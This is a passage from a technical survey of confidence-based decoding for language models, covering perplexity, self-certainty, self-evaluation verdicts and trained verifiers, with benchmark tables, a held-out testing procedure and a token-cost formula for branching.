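| GPQA (100 questions) | 57.0% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 75.8% | 69.3% | 80.3% |
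| AIME 2025 | 67.3% | 63.3% | 72.8% |

On the easy test, the choice made little difference. On the harder ones, choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity did worse than taking an arbitrary sample. The answers it selected on AIME 2024 averaged about 18,600 tokens, compared with 14,000 for a single sample, which is consistent with easy tokens diluting doubtful ones in the average. The AIME tests have only 30 problems each, but Qwen3-32B's score also fell by between three and four points on both.

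### Scoring a few words at a time

One response is to compare candidates that continue the same opening for a few words. These differ less in length and content than longer candidates do, so their probabilities are easier to compare.

Cautious Next Token Prediction decides how many continuations to sample from the entropy H of the next token:

N = max(1, min(10, ⌊10 · (H − 0.01)/(1.5 − 0.01)⌋))

The first token of the apples answer, with an entropy of 1.25, would get eight trials. Even the confident token with an entropy of 0.43 would get two. Each trial runs to the next punctuation mark, and the decoder keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found:

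| Method | GSM8K | Tokens per answer | MATH (200 questions) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 79.8% | 150 | 41.5% | 290 |
| Cautious Next Token Prediction | 81.6% | 460 | 47.1% | 870 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 82.3% | 740 | 48.0% | 1,460 |
| Majority vote of 40 | 84.8% | 6,030 | 56.0% | 11,700 |

Perplexity thus helped when used to choose each phrase but hurt when used to choose whole answers. However, on GSM8K the method sampled at a temperature of 1.2 and the ordinary sampling baseline at 0.6, so that comparison changes both the temperature and the way text is chosen. Beam search was slightly more accurate than the method but used 60% to 70% more tokens. With a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the method raised accuracy on the MATH questions from 32.5% to 37.7%. But adding it to a 40-sample vote on GSM8K lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 71.7%.

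Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that their method is more likely than a single sample to produce a fully correct text. The proof assumes that whenever the correct continuation is among the trials, it has the lowest perplexity, which is what the objection disputes. One of their experiments shows how this assumption can fail. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the method gave truthful and informative answers 74.0% of the time. When the decoder instead sampled six trials at every step, regardless of the model's confidence, the rate fell to 3.8% because the answers filled with repeated text.

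AdaDec's short lookahead for code also chooses by average log-probability, which amounts to choosing by perplexity. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a function must check whether all the keys of a dictionary are in the same case. Greedy decoding produced a program that treated every key as a string and crashed on the number 8. The entropy was 2.20 at the point where greedy decoding went wrong, and the lookahead there led to a version that checks the type of each key first.

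AdaDec showed no benefit from looking ahead more than five tokens. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved 62.8% of HumanEval+ with two tokens of lookahead, 65.2% with five and between 63.4% and 64.6% with more. These scores differ by at most four problems out of 164, so five tokens may not be the best length. AdaDec also added less time to greedy decoding than beam search did, with an average of 0.75 seconds per problem on HumanEval+ compared with 7.35, and 7.5 seconds on DevEval compared with 24.6.

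### A gate that reads internal states

Kingetsu and colleagues replace probabilities with a score computed from the model's activations. Their method builds on speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting several tokens ahead and checking them together. The usual check uses only probabilities, so it can accept a fluent mistake.

In each cycle, the model drafts four continuations of ten tokens. For every opening part of a draft, the gate averages the activations over its tokens at each layer and measures how this average changes from one layer to the next. The change after layer ℓ has a size M and an angle A, and Z is the total change from the first layer to the last. The score is

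s = |(1/L) · Σ (M/Z) · e^(iA)|

where L is the number of layer-to-layer changes. This is the length of an average of L arrows. It is high when the changes are large relative to Z and turn through similar angles, which earlier research linked to coherent reasoning. The decoder keeps the longest opening whose score, averaged over its tokens, passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on 50 prompts without answers, so it controls how often drafts pass, but not how often they are right.

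With Qwen3-8B, the gate scored 98.0% on GSM8K, 92.0% on MATH-500 and 61.0% on GPQA, which is 0.5 to 2.7 points more than a vote of four. Each of these three tests had 100 questions, so the leads are at most three questions. The vote scored about two points higher on both AIME tests. The gate helped the weaker Llama-3.1-8B more, scoring 85.5% on GSM8K against 81.3% for the vote.

It's less clear that the activations themselves are the reason. With the same gate but drafts scored by average log-probability, accuracy on MATH-500 was 90.7%, about one question lower. Using the activation score to choose among complete answers did worse than a single sample on both AIME tests. On the hard questions in GPQA and AIME, the gate accepted drafts about as often in wrong solutions as in right ones. The activation score's clearest advantage over log-probability is speed. It takes 183 seconds per problem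 instead of 272 because it doesn't require computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### Scoring steps, especially early ones

*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) applies self-certainty to reasoning steps. The model samples two, four or eight versions of the next step, keeps the one with the highest self-certainty and repeats this for up to 40 steps. On MATH-500, with five Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method beat greedy decoding and in several cases matched or beat a majority vote over two, four or eight sampled answers.

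A majority vote between two samples is a very weak baseline. The two answers either agree or tie, and if ties are broken at random, the expected accuracy is the same as that of a single sample. Beating this baseline shows that the score carries some information, but not that it is better than voting over more samples.

In a test of Qwen2.5-3B on 100 MATH-500 problems, selecting among 16 candidates per step gave the highest accuracy when limited to the first few steps. Accuracy fell when selection continued throughout. Legrand and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, meaning that repeated selection for confidence eventually favours text in which the model is confident for the wrong reasons. They also report that correct solutions had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. That comparison pools different problems, so part of the gap may arise because easy problems produce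 solutions that are both confident and correct.

### Choosing which tokens to count

Another response to the objection is to leave most of the text out of the score. Chain-of-thought decoding, the method for which Wang and Zhou collected their glasses example, tries the ten most probable first tokens and continues each greedily. It then scores only the m tokens of the final answer, by the average gap between the most probable token and the runner-up:

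Δ = (1/m) · Σ (p₁ − p₂)

On the 100 GSM8K questions, choosing the most probable path gave 37% accuracy, correcting for length gave 51%, and choosing the path with the largest Δ gave 72%. All three methods chose from the same ten paths, so the improvement came entirely from where in the path the decoder measured confidence.

This is partly because an answer is almost certain once a path has written out the working, but not when the path guesses. Δ therefore reflects whether a path contains reasoning as well as whether that reasoning is right. That was very useful with PaLM-2, which often answered without any working. In a reasoning model, the text before the answer has already determined it on every path, so Δ should be close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

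*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which introduced the DeepConf method, scores a long solution by its least confident stretches, because an average over the whole text could hide a short breakdown among thousands of easy tokens. It computes confidence from the log-probabilities of the leading candidate tokens and averages it over a sliding window. The method then discards the least confident solutions and weights the votes of the rest by confidence. With 512 samples from GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for a majority vote. Confidence was therefore refining a vote that was already nearly always right, which is much easier than replacing one. A version that stops a solution as soon as its confidence drops too far cut the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

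### Training confidence to track correctness

Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, in *Guided by Gut*, accept that raw confidence is unreliable and train the model to improve it. Their step confidence, C, is the inverse of perplexity, so it lies between 0 and 1. They use reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on both the final answer and the model's confidence in the last steps of the solution:

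right answer: 1 + C⁴

wrong answer: 1 − 10 · C⁴

At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 1.66 for a right answer and −5.56 for a wrong one. At 0.5, the rewards are 1.06 and 0.38. The model loses far more by being confidently wrong than it gains by being confidently right. Training used 817 mathematics problems and took about a day on two graphics processors.

Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average confidence of 0.97 in right answers and 0.95 in wrong ones. After training, the averages were 0.95 and 0.88. The 7-billion-parameter version started with a wider gap, at 0.96 and 0.82, and ended at 0.94 and 0.69.

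The search grows 16 separate trees. In each, the model writes two candidates for the next step and keeps the better one, adding a small bonus for steps that introduce new words. A vote weighted by confidence then picks the final answer. These are average accuracies over four runs, in per cent, with 32 paths or samples:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
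| 1.5B, majority vote | 52.2 | 34.4 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| 1.5B, Guided by Gut | 58.9 | 37.5 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| 7B, majority vote | 72.2 | 51.1 | 96.1 | 92.5 |
| 7B, Guided by Gut | 71.7 | 52.5 | 96.3 | 94.1 |

The only large gain is the smaller model's on AIME 2024, at two problems out of 30. The same search scored 54.5% there without the extra training and 54.9% with training that rewarded only correct answers. The penalty for misplaced confidence therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, though the evidence is again a difference of one or two problems. To store partial computations, the search used about half as much memory as the vote.

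Selecting more heavily by confidence again gave worse results. With the total held at 32 paths, comparing four candidates per step instead of two lowered the AIME 2024 score from 58.9% to 47.0%, and comparing eight lowered it to 44.0%. The versions with four and eight candidates also had fewer trees and so less variety, which may explain some of the drop.

A model's confidence in its own reasoning steps can compete with an external evaluator, even without extra training. Using this confidence to guide a search with 32 paths, Ghasemabadi and colleagues got 80.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The same search got 80.7% to 82.0% when guided by one of three trained verifiers with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Using a verifier took about 1.5 minutes per question, compared with 0.2 minutes using confidence.

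Local Branch Routing, Yin and colleagues' method, trains a router to produce the score. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about as much as the smaller one described earlier, reaching 83.1% on MATH-500 compared with 74.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A second token of lookahead helped the larger model more, raising MATH-500 to 85.6% and AIME 2025 from 23.4% to 28.0%, but it requires processing nine new tokens for every one kept, instead of three.

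Yin and colleagues found that the router did consistently worse when it scored each candidate without comparing it with the others. That makes sense, since decoding means choosing the best of a few alternatives. Perplexity and self-certainty also score each candidate on its own.

### Probabilities compared with a prompted verdict

Perplexity and entropy reflect doubt about wording as well as content. A verdict on correctness should in principle concern only the content, and the model gives it after seeing the whole candidate. But a verdict requires an extra pass over the text and can introduce different errors.

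Few studies directly compare probability-based scores with prompted judgments. Kang and colleagues tested universal self-consistency, which shows the model all the candidates in one prompt and asks it to pick the most consistent. With 8 candidates, it matched self-certainty on GSM8K (87.3% each) and MATH (54.7% against 54.6%). With 64 candidates on GSM8K, universal self-consistency fell to 85.7% while self-certainty rose to 88.9%. The drop may reflect the crowded prompt more than a weakness in prompted judgments, because self-evaluation scores each candidate separately. In Buvanesh and colleagues' search, prompted ratings were competitive with DeepConf.

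The choice of method can depend on how much access the provider gives to the model. Perplexity needs only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, but self-certainty needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and the gate and the router need the activations. If the provider withholds all of these, the only remaining option is to ask the model to say whether its answer is correct.

When a model's probabilities and its evaluations of its own answers are both available, the probabilities are most useful for breaking ties among answers that a vote already favours, choosing among a handful of short continuations, and scoring code or other open-ended text that can't be put to a vote. They are least reliable for picking one winner from many long answers. Each score can also correct errors in the other, as happened in Xie and colleagues' search over reasoning steps.

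## Testing whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

An evaluator can only help on questions where the branches end differently. Suppose a decoder tries two branches on each of 100 questions. Both lead to a right answer on 45 questions and both lead to a wrong one on 15. On the other 40, the contested questions, one branch is right and the other wrong. If the most probable token leads to the right answer on 60% of the contested questions, greedy decoding gets 45 + 24 = 69 questions right. An evaluator that ranks the right branch first with probability r gets 45 + 40r:

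| How the decoder chooses | Right branch chosen on contested questions | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator no better than chance | 50% | 65 |
| Most probable token | 60% | 69 |
| Weak evaluator | 62% | 69.8 |
| Strong evaluator | 90% | 81 |
| Perfect evaluator | 100% | 85 |

In general, if c is the share of contested questions and d is how often the default token is right on them, then

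gain = c · (r − d)

The evaluator has to beat the default choice, which is harder than beating chance. An evaluator that ranks 58% of the pairs correctly does better than chance, but relying on it would lower the total from 69 to 68.2. The gain can also be small because c is small, as when a strong model takes an easy test.

A decoder can use a weak evaluator better by overriding the default only when the evaluator's scores are far apart. Suppose the evaluator with 62% accuracy is right 75% of the time on the half of the contested questions where its two scores differ most, and 49% of the time on the rest. If the default is right 60% of the time in both halves, overriding it only in the first half gives 72 correct answers: 45 on the uncontested questions, 15 in the first half and 12 in the second. The token probability in Luo and colleagues' combined score has a similar but very weak effect,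 since a lead of 0.03 in the self-evaluation score is usually enough to override it.

Extra candidates make the evaluator's task harder. If one of five completions is right, its score has to beat four others. If the scores of right and wrong completions follow bell curves of equal width, an evaluator that ranks 62% of pairs correctly would pick the right completion out of five about 31% of the time, and one that ranks 90% correctly would do so about 74% of the time.

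### Recognising easy questions is not enough

Many published tests of self-evaluation pool the answers to different questions, which can make an evaluator look much better at choosing between answers than it is. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and the scorer gives all ten a 1. One answer to the second question is right, and the scorer gives all ten a 0. When every right answer is compared with every wrong one across both questions, the right answer wins 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within each question, every comparison is a tie. The scores separate the easy question from the hard one, but they can't be used to choose between two branches of either one.

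Calibration doesn't measure whether a scorer separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A scorer that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing among answers to a question because they all get the same score.

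They then tested four ways of getting a score from nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 answers per question on four reasoning tests. The researchers measured within-question ranking as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, in which the right answer scored higher. They also used the scores to weight a majority vote:

| Score | Calibration error | Within-question ranking | Samples an ordinary vote needs to match 10 weighted ones |
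|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Written confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the answer, corrected for length | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The score with the lowest calibration error was the least useful for voting. The better a score ranked answers to the same question, the more useful it was, with no exceptions among the four scores. With so few scores, the two orders would match exactly by chance one time in 24, but there is also a clear reason to expect the match. The best within-question figure, 62.3%, is close to that of the weak evaluator in the first table. A score this weak can still improve a vote, because a vote combines many small preferences instead of relying on a single choice.

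*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) separates calibration from resolution, which measures how much the share of right answers varies between high and low scores. A scorer that gives everything the same score has zero resolution. Three kinds of confidence had almost the same calibration error, between 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement among the model's answers had more than twice the resolution of its stated confidence. Resolution is measured across different questions, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a scorer can choose between branches for the same question.

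Zhou and colleagues measured both abilities in five reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, on AIME problems and the science questions in GPQA. They measured certainty mainly by the average gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth, which is similar to self-certainty, and did not prompt for verdicts. In 74.0% of comparisons between two questions, average certainty was higher on the question the model answered correctly more often. When a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, the right one had the higher certainty 61.5% of the time. This within-question figure ranged from 67.4% for Qwen3-8B to 52.9% for GPT-OSS-20B, which is close to chance.

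When the researchers pooled all the answers, the right answer ranked above the wrong one in 79.9% of pairs. The figure was this high because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. When they compared only answers to the same question, weighting each pair equally, the right answer ranked higher in just 58.3% of pairs. Part of this difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which are easy to tell apart. After the researchers removed these, the figure for comparing questions fell from 74.0% to 66.6%, and its advantage over ranking answers to the same question was no longer statistically clear.

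The position of the scored tokens also mattered. Certainty over the first part of an answer indicated how hard the question was, but it barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Scoring only the final answer's tokens raised within-question ranking to 63.3%. This is a reason to complete each branch before scoring it, as Luo and colleagues do.

### A test to run on held-out questions

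Anyone with a set of questions and known answers can check an evaluator before using it to steer decoding:

1. Collect questions like those the decoder will face, and keep them separate from any used to choose the prompt or the weight α.
2. Run the decoder up to its branch points and complete the candidates with the same rule it will use in practice. Mark each completion right or wrong.
3. Keep the contested questions, those with at least one right and one wrong completion, and record how often the default token leads to a right one.
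4. Score every completion with the exact prompt the decoder will use. For each question, calculate the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right completion scores higher, counting ties as half. Average this over the questions.
5. Let the evaluator choose on each contested question and compare its accuracy with the default's.

Suppose one question has three right completions with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones with scores of 0.8 and 0.3. The right completion scores higher in four of the six right-wrong pairs, so the within-question ranking is 67%. The evaluator would still choose correctly, because the completion with the highest score is right. The fourth step therefore measures how much information the scores contain, and the fifth tests whether the decoder will benefit from it.

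Completions from the real decoder matter because an evaluator that easily rejects another model's mistakes may accept those of the model it guides. The fifth step can also require many questions, because the comparison depends only on those where the evaluator is right and the default is wrong, or the reverse. If, on 200 contested questions, only the evaluator is right on 50 and only the default is right on 38, the evaluator leads by 6 percentage points. That lead is (50 − 38)/√(50 + 38) = 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With the same rate of disagreement, confirming a lead of 2 points would take more than 4,000 contested questions, though a few dozen are enough to confirm a lead of 30.

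### Choosing among a model's own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can improve their accuracy by choosing among their own answers. Each model sampled several answers to a question, then was given them all in one prompt and asked to pick the best. The researchers compared its pick with a random one from the same answers. The tests covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and instruction following, and the models ranged from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4-Turbo.

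In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's pick was not significantly better than the random one. The two exceptions were on TriviaQA, where Llama-2-70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 2.1. Some models' picks were less accurate than random ones. With the chat version of Llama-2-70B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 42.5% to 36.6%. Stronger models tended to do better, but GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

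Despite these results, the models may have had some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The gain depends on c as well as on r, and a model that is right 93.6% of the time can't have many contested questions. A gain of one point is also too small to be significant on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. But a random pick is an easy baseline, and most of the models barely beat it or did worse.

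Giving the Llama-2 chat models two or three times as many worked examples, or examples that explained the choice, made little consistent difference to how well they chose the right answer. They chose much better when Jiang and colleagues made the wrong answers easier to spot, by replacing wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions and multiplying or dividing wrong GSM8K answers by 100. So the models could reject absurd answers but struggled to reject plausible mistakes of their own, which limits Kalai and colleagues' argument about random errors.

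Two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, gained 4 to 6 points on the trivia and misconception tests. Their initial training included filling gaps in text as well as predicting the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may explain the difference, though the models' training data also differed.

For factual questions, the result may depend on how often a fact appeared in training. Davidson and colleagues found that their models were better at confirming facts than at producing them only when the facts had appeared within a certain range of frequencies. Above that range, the models could also produce the facts, and the advantage disappeared. Many TriviaQA questions are about well-documented facts, so some may fall above that range.

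### How good an evaluator a search needs

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, deliberately varied the evaluator's accuracy. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird tests and Python programs for GSM8K. The researchers compared greedy decoding with re-ranking five complete programs and with a tree search that builds a program one line or clause at a time. Like Luo and colleagues' decoder, the search completes each partial output before scoring it.

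They first simulated evaluators using the known answers. With probability τ, the simulated evaluator returned the true score s, and otherwise it returned 1 − s. If a right program's true score is 1 and a wrong one's is 0, the evaluator ranks a pair correctly when both scores are true, which has probability τ². When it reverses exactly one of them, the scores tie, which has probability 2τ(1 − τ). Counting ties as half gives

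τ² + τ(1 − τ) = τ

so τ is also the share of pairs ranked correctly, as in the first table.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator's accuracy, τ, rose, but no method beat greedy decoding on the database queries until τ reached about 80%. Tree search did worse than re-ranking at 80% or below and did better only at about 90%. Tree search calls the evaluator many times, and one high score for a bad partial program can lead the search down the wrong branch.

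The researchers then measured how often real evaluators gave the right program in a pair the higher score, using the probability of "Yes" as the score. These are the results in per cent:

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, judging its own programs | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge | 69.7 | 62.1 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
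| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the program's output | 83.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the program's output | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |

Re-ranking with CodeLlama's own scores gave roughly the results the arithmetic predicts. On GSM8K, CodeLlama ranked 62.2% of pairs correctly, and re-ranking reached 39.7% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for greedy decoding. On Spider, it ranked 58.2% of pairs correctly, and re-ranking lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 57.5%. Accuracy with tree search was lower still, at 55.5%.

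Running the programs helped more than changing the model on the database queries, whereas a stronger model helped more on GSM8K. In 25 of 50 sampled Bird pairs that CodeLlama had ranked wrongly, it had preferred a query that wouldn't run. When the researchers gave such queries a score of zero and showed the model the output of the others, the re-ranking score rose to 65.5% on Spider and from 13.3% to 21.0% on Bird, where greedy decoding scored 16.0%. Running the programs gave the evaluator information that the model didn't have when it wrote them, whereas a verdict prompt that only repeats the question and answer doesn't add any such information.

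The 90% threshold comes from one search procedure and randomly simulated errors, so it isn't universal. A real evaluator may overrate the same kind of mistake every time. High accuracy also didn't guarantee much benefit from searching. Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search beat re-ranking significantly only on Spider, by 76.2% to 71.0%.

### Using a stronger model as the evaluator

Luo and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much their decoder loses through weak self-evaluation. Llama-2-7B continued to write the answers and complete the branches, but other models supplied the scores. The test was XieZhi, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and α was 1, so the scores alone determined the choice:

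| Evaluator | Its accuracy when answering directly | Llama-2-7B's accuracy when it guides the decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B itself | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.3% | 58.4% |
| Yi-34B | 66.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 68.1% | 58.8% |

With Yi-34B as the evaluator, Llama-2-7B answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, so the branches must have included a right answer at least that often. Greedy decoding scored 31.2%, so an improvement of at least 30.8 points was possible. Using Llama-2-7B's own scores improved accuracy by 6.8 points.

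The model that answered best was not the best evaluator. Qwen1.5-72B answered more questions correctly than Yi-34B but guided the decoding less well, though the 3.2-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. The two Llama-3 models are stronger evidence, because their direct accuracies differed by 1.9 points but the larger one was 7.9 points better as an evaluator. Accuracy at answering is therefore only a rough substitute for testing an evaluator directly.

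Every outside evaluator would have scored higher by answering the questions itself. Asking Yi-34B directly, without branching, would get 66.5%. An outside evaluator makes more sense when checking takes much less compute than answering, or when the evaluator is a small trained verifier that can't write good answers.

### Inflated scores for the model's own answers

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Across six open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. When the models expressed confidence in words such as "high" or "very low", the difference was 26.8 points. The effect also appeared in mathematics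 and open-ended questions. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the difference was 7.6 points with P(True) and 22.2 points with verbal ratings.

If the inflation were uniform, it wouldn't affect the choice of branch. Scores of 0.60 and 0.40 that both rise by 0.15 become 0.75 and 0.55, so the first is still higher. This also holds for Luo and colleagues' combined score, since every candidate gains the same amount. Uniform inflation would still affect a decoder that compares scores with a fixed threshold. For example, a decoder that stops searching once an answer scores above 0.9 could stop too soon.

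The inflation was not fully uniform. Some wrong answers scored close to 0 when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. An increase that large could push a wrong answer's score above a right one's. The study doesn't report how often this happened, although it could be calculated from the MMLU data, since the models scored all four options for each question.

The researchers recommend placing the answer in the user's message when asking the model for a verdict, which reduced calibration error in nearly every case. This is easy to try, but only a test of how well the model ranks answers to the same question can show whether it helps a decoder choose between them. The experiment isolates the effect of whom an answer is attributed to. The models had to treat all four options as their own, including ones they would never have chosen, so the experiment doesn't measure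 how hard it is for a model to recognise its actual mistakes.

### Judging answers separately or side by side

An evaluator can score each candidate in a separate prompt, as in Luo and colleagues' method, or compare several candidates in one. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tests both approaches with five models, from Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1. Each model sampled four answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU (without the answer options) and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. It then either judged each answer separately with a "Yes" or "No", or picked one by letter from a list of all four.

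Their measure of reliability, CalAUC, is the chance that a right answer to one question scores above a wrong answer to another. It can't show how well a model chooses among answers to the same question, but the accuracy of the chosen answers can. These are averages over the 15 combinations of model and test, calculated from the published results:

| How the model chooses or scores | Accuracy of the chosen answers | CalAUC |
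|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, scored by P(True) | 44.0% | 63.3% |
| Most probable of four, corrected for length | 45.3% | 63.8% |
| Separate verdicts on the four | 46.8% | 64.0% |
| Side-by-side choice among the four | 47.1% | 53.3% |

Comparing the answers side by side worked about as well for choosing one as judging them separately, but the side-by-side scores were close to chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones across questions. These scores reflect how much better one candidate looks than the others, so they can be high when all four are wrong and low when several give the same right answer. In one of the published examples, three of GPT-4.1's four candidates correctly named California as the state that produces the most peaches, and one named Georgia. Judged separately, the three right answers scored 0.98 or 0.99 and the wrong one scored 0.42.

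Ranking these methods by CalAUC would mean rejecting the one that chose answers best on average. Choosing by either kind of verdict improved on choosing the most probable answer by less than 2 points. The gain over the greedy answer is larger, but much of it comes from GPT-4.1. Choosing by probability alone raised that model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 65.0% to 71.6%, and that part of the gain can't be due to self-evaluation.

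Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation is about as reliable in small models as in large ones. They base this on the CalAUC of the best of nine methods in each case, so their evidence supports using small models to flag doubtful answers more than using them to choose between branches. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, however, P(True) scores for greedy answers had a CalAUC of between 50.0% and 50.9% on all three tests, which is no better than chance.

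Comparing solutions has a much clearer advantage over scoring them separately when the solutions are long. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports that, on 500 pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems, a model identified the right one 86% of the time when it saw both together, but only 59% when it scored them separately. When scoring separately, the model accepted most of the right solutions but also too many wrong ones, so many candidates had equal scores. *V₁* (2026) also found that comparison worked better for GPT-OSS-20B on recent programming problems for which the model had written both right and wrong solutions.

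Side-by-side comparison may have helped so little in Kapikiran and colleagues' tests because of the type of task. An evaluator comparing two short factual answers has little to go on beyond what it already knows, but when two programs differ in one line, it can examine that line. Comparing two solutions at a time is also simpler than choosing among four. A decoder with five candidates at a branch point could compare all ten pairs and keep the candidate with the most wins, but this would take ten verdicts instead of five, each with twice as much text to read. An accuracy of 86% would be well above the default in the first table, but still below the level at which tree search became worthwhile for Chen, White and colleagues.

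### Training a model to check its answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to judge their own answers, which made the models better at assessing separate solutions. They also checked whether these judgments helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model choose an answer.

The model sampled several solutions and judged each one, and the final choice combined these verdicts with a majority vote. The changes relative to the vote alone, in percentage points, were:

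| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| To answer | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| To judge | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The model's verdicts were useless or harmful unless it had been trained to judge. After training, they helped on three of the four tests, but the gains were small. The model gained one problem out of 30 on AIME and six out of 500 on MATH-500. Still, the verdicts could change a vote only if they differed between answers to the same question, so these gains are better evidence that the model can rank such answers than its accuracy at judging separate solutions is.

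The training could probably target this ability more directly by pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The right and wrong answers in each batch came from many different questions, so a model could get some of its reward by learning which questions it tends to get wrong, without using the answer itself. With pairs, the question alone would no longer predict whether an answer is right.

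The ability to judge also seems to help while the model is still writing. Chen, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into the openings of solutions to 1,545 problems, then had the 7-billion-parameter model continue them. The version trained to judge reached the right answer more often than either the original model or the version trained to answer. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave higher average accuracy on six mathematics tests than training only to answer, by 2.5 points for the smallest model, 0.9 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest. A model trained this way may correct some mistakes before a decoder needs to intervene, leaving fewer contested questions for the evaluator.

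## Counting the cost and comparing at equal cost

An evaluator that ranks branches well can still be a poor use of compute. Every completion the decoder generates and discards could have been another sampled answer in a majority vote. Branching is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy more than the vote would with the same number of tokens.

### A formula for the cost

Suppose the final answer has L tokens. The decoder stops at b branch points, tries k candidates at each and writes an average of R tokens to complete each candidate. Then

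tokens written = L + b · k · R

The evaluator reads every completed answer, together with a question and instructions that take up q tokens:

tokens read = b · k · (q + L)

The verdicts add almost nothing to the writing.

Luo and colleagues allow up to five branch points with five candidates at each. If the decoder branches five times early in a 200-token answer, with about 180 tokens left each time, the lookahead writes 5 × 5 × 180 = 4,500 tokens. The total of 4,700 is 23.5 times what greedy decoding would write, enough for a majority vote among 23 answers. If q is 100, the evaluator also reads 25 × 300 = 7,500 tokens. If reading a token counts as much as writing one, the total is 12,200, enough for a vote among about 60 answers that share one reading of the question.

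These are upper limits, since some answers contain fewer than five branch points. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that lookahead slows decoding, but they don't report how many tokens it used.

Branching early takes more tokens. If the five branch points were spread evenly through the answer, about 100 tokens would remain at each on average, and the total would be 2,700 tokens, or 13.5 times greedy decoding. The cap on branch points matters even more in long solutions. With a cap, the ratio to greedy decoding stays the same however long the answer is, but without one, the total grows with the square of the length. A 10,000-token solution with a branch point every 40 tokens would have 250 branch points, and completing five candidates at each would take 6.25 million tokens, 625 times the length of the solution.

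### What a decoder can save

The simplest way to save tokens is to reuse the completion of the chosen token. With greedy lookahead, the decoder then writes at most 21 completions instead of 25. In the example, this reduces the total to 20 + 21 × 180 = 3,800 tokens, equal to 19 answers. Luo and colleagues mention reusing computation as future work.

A model can cache its intermediate results for the question and the opening of the answer, so that all the candidates share them. Without a cache, the model would have to reprocess about 120 tokens before generating each of the 25 completions.

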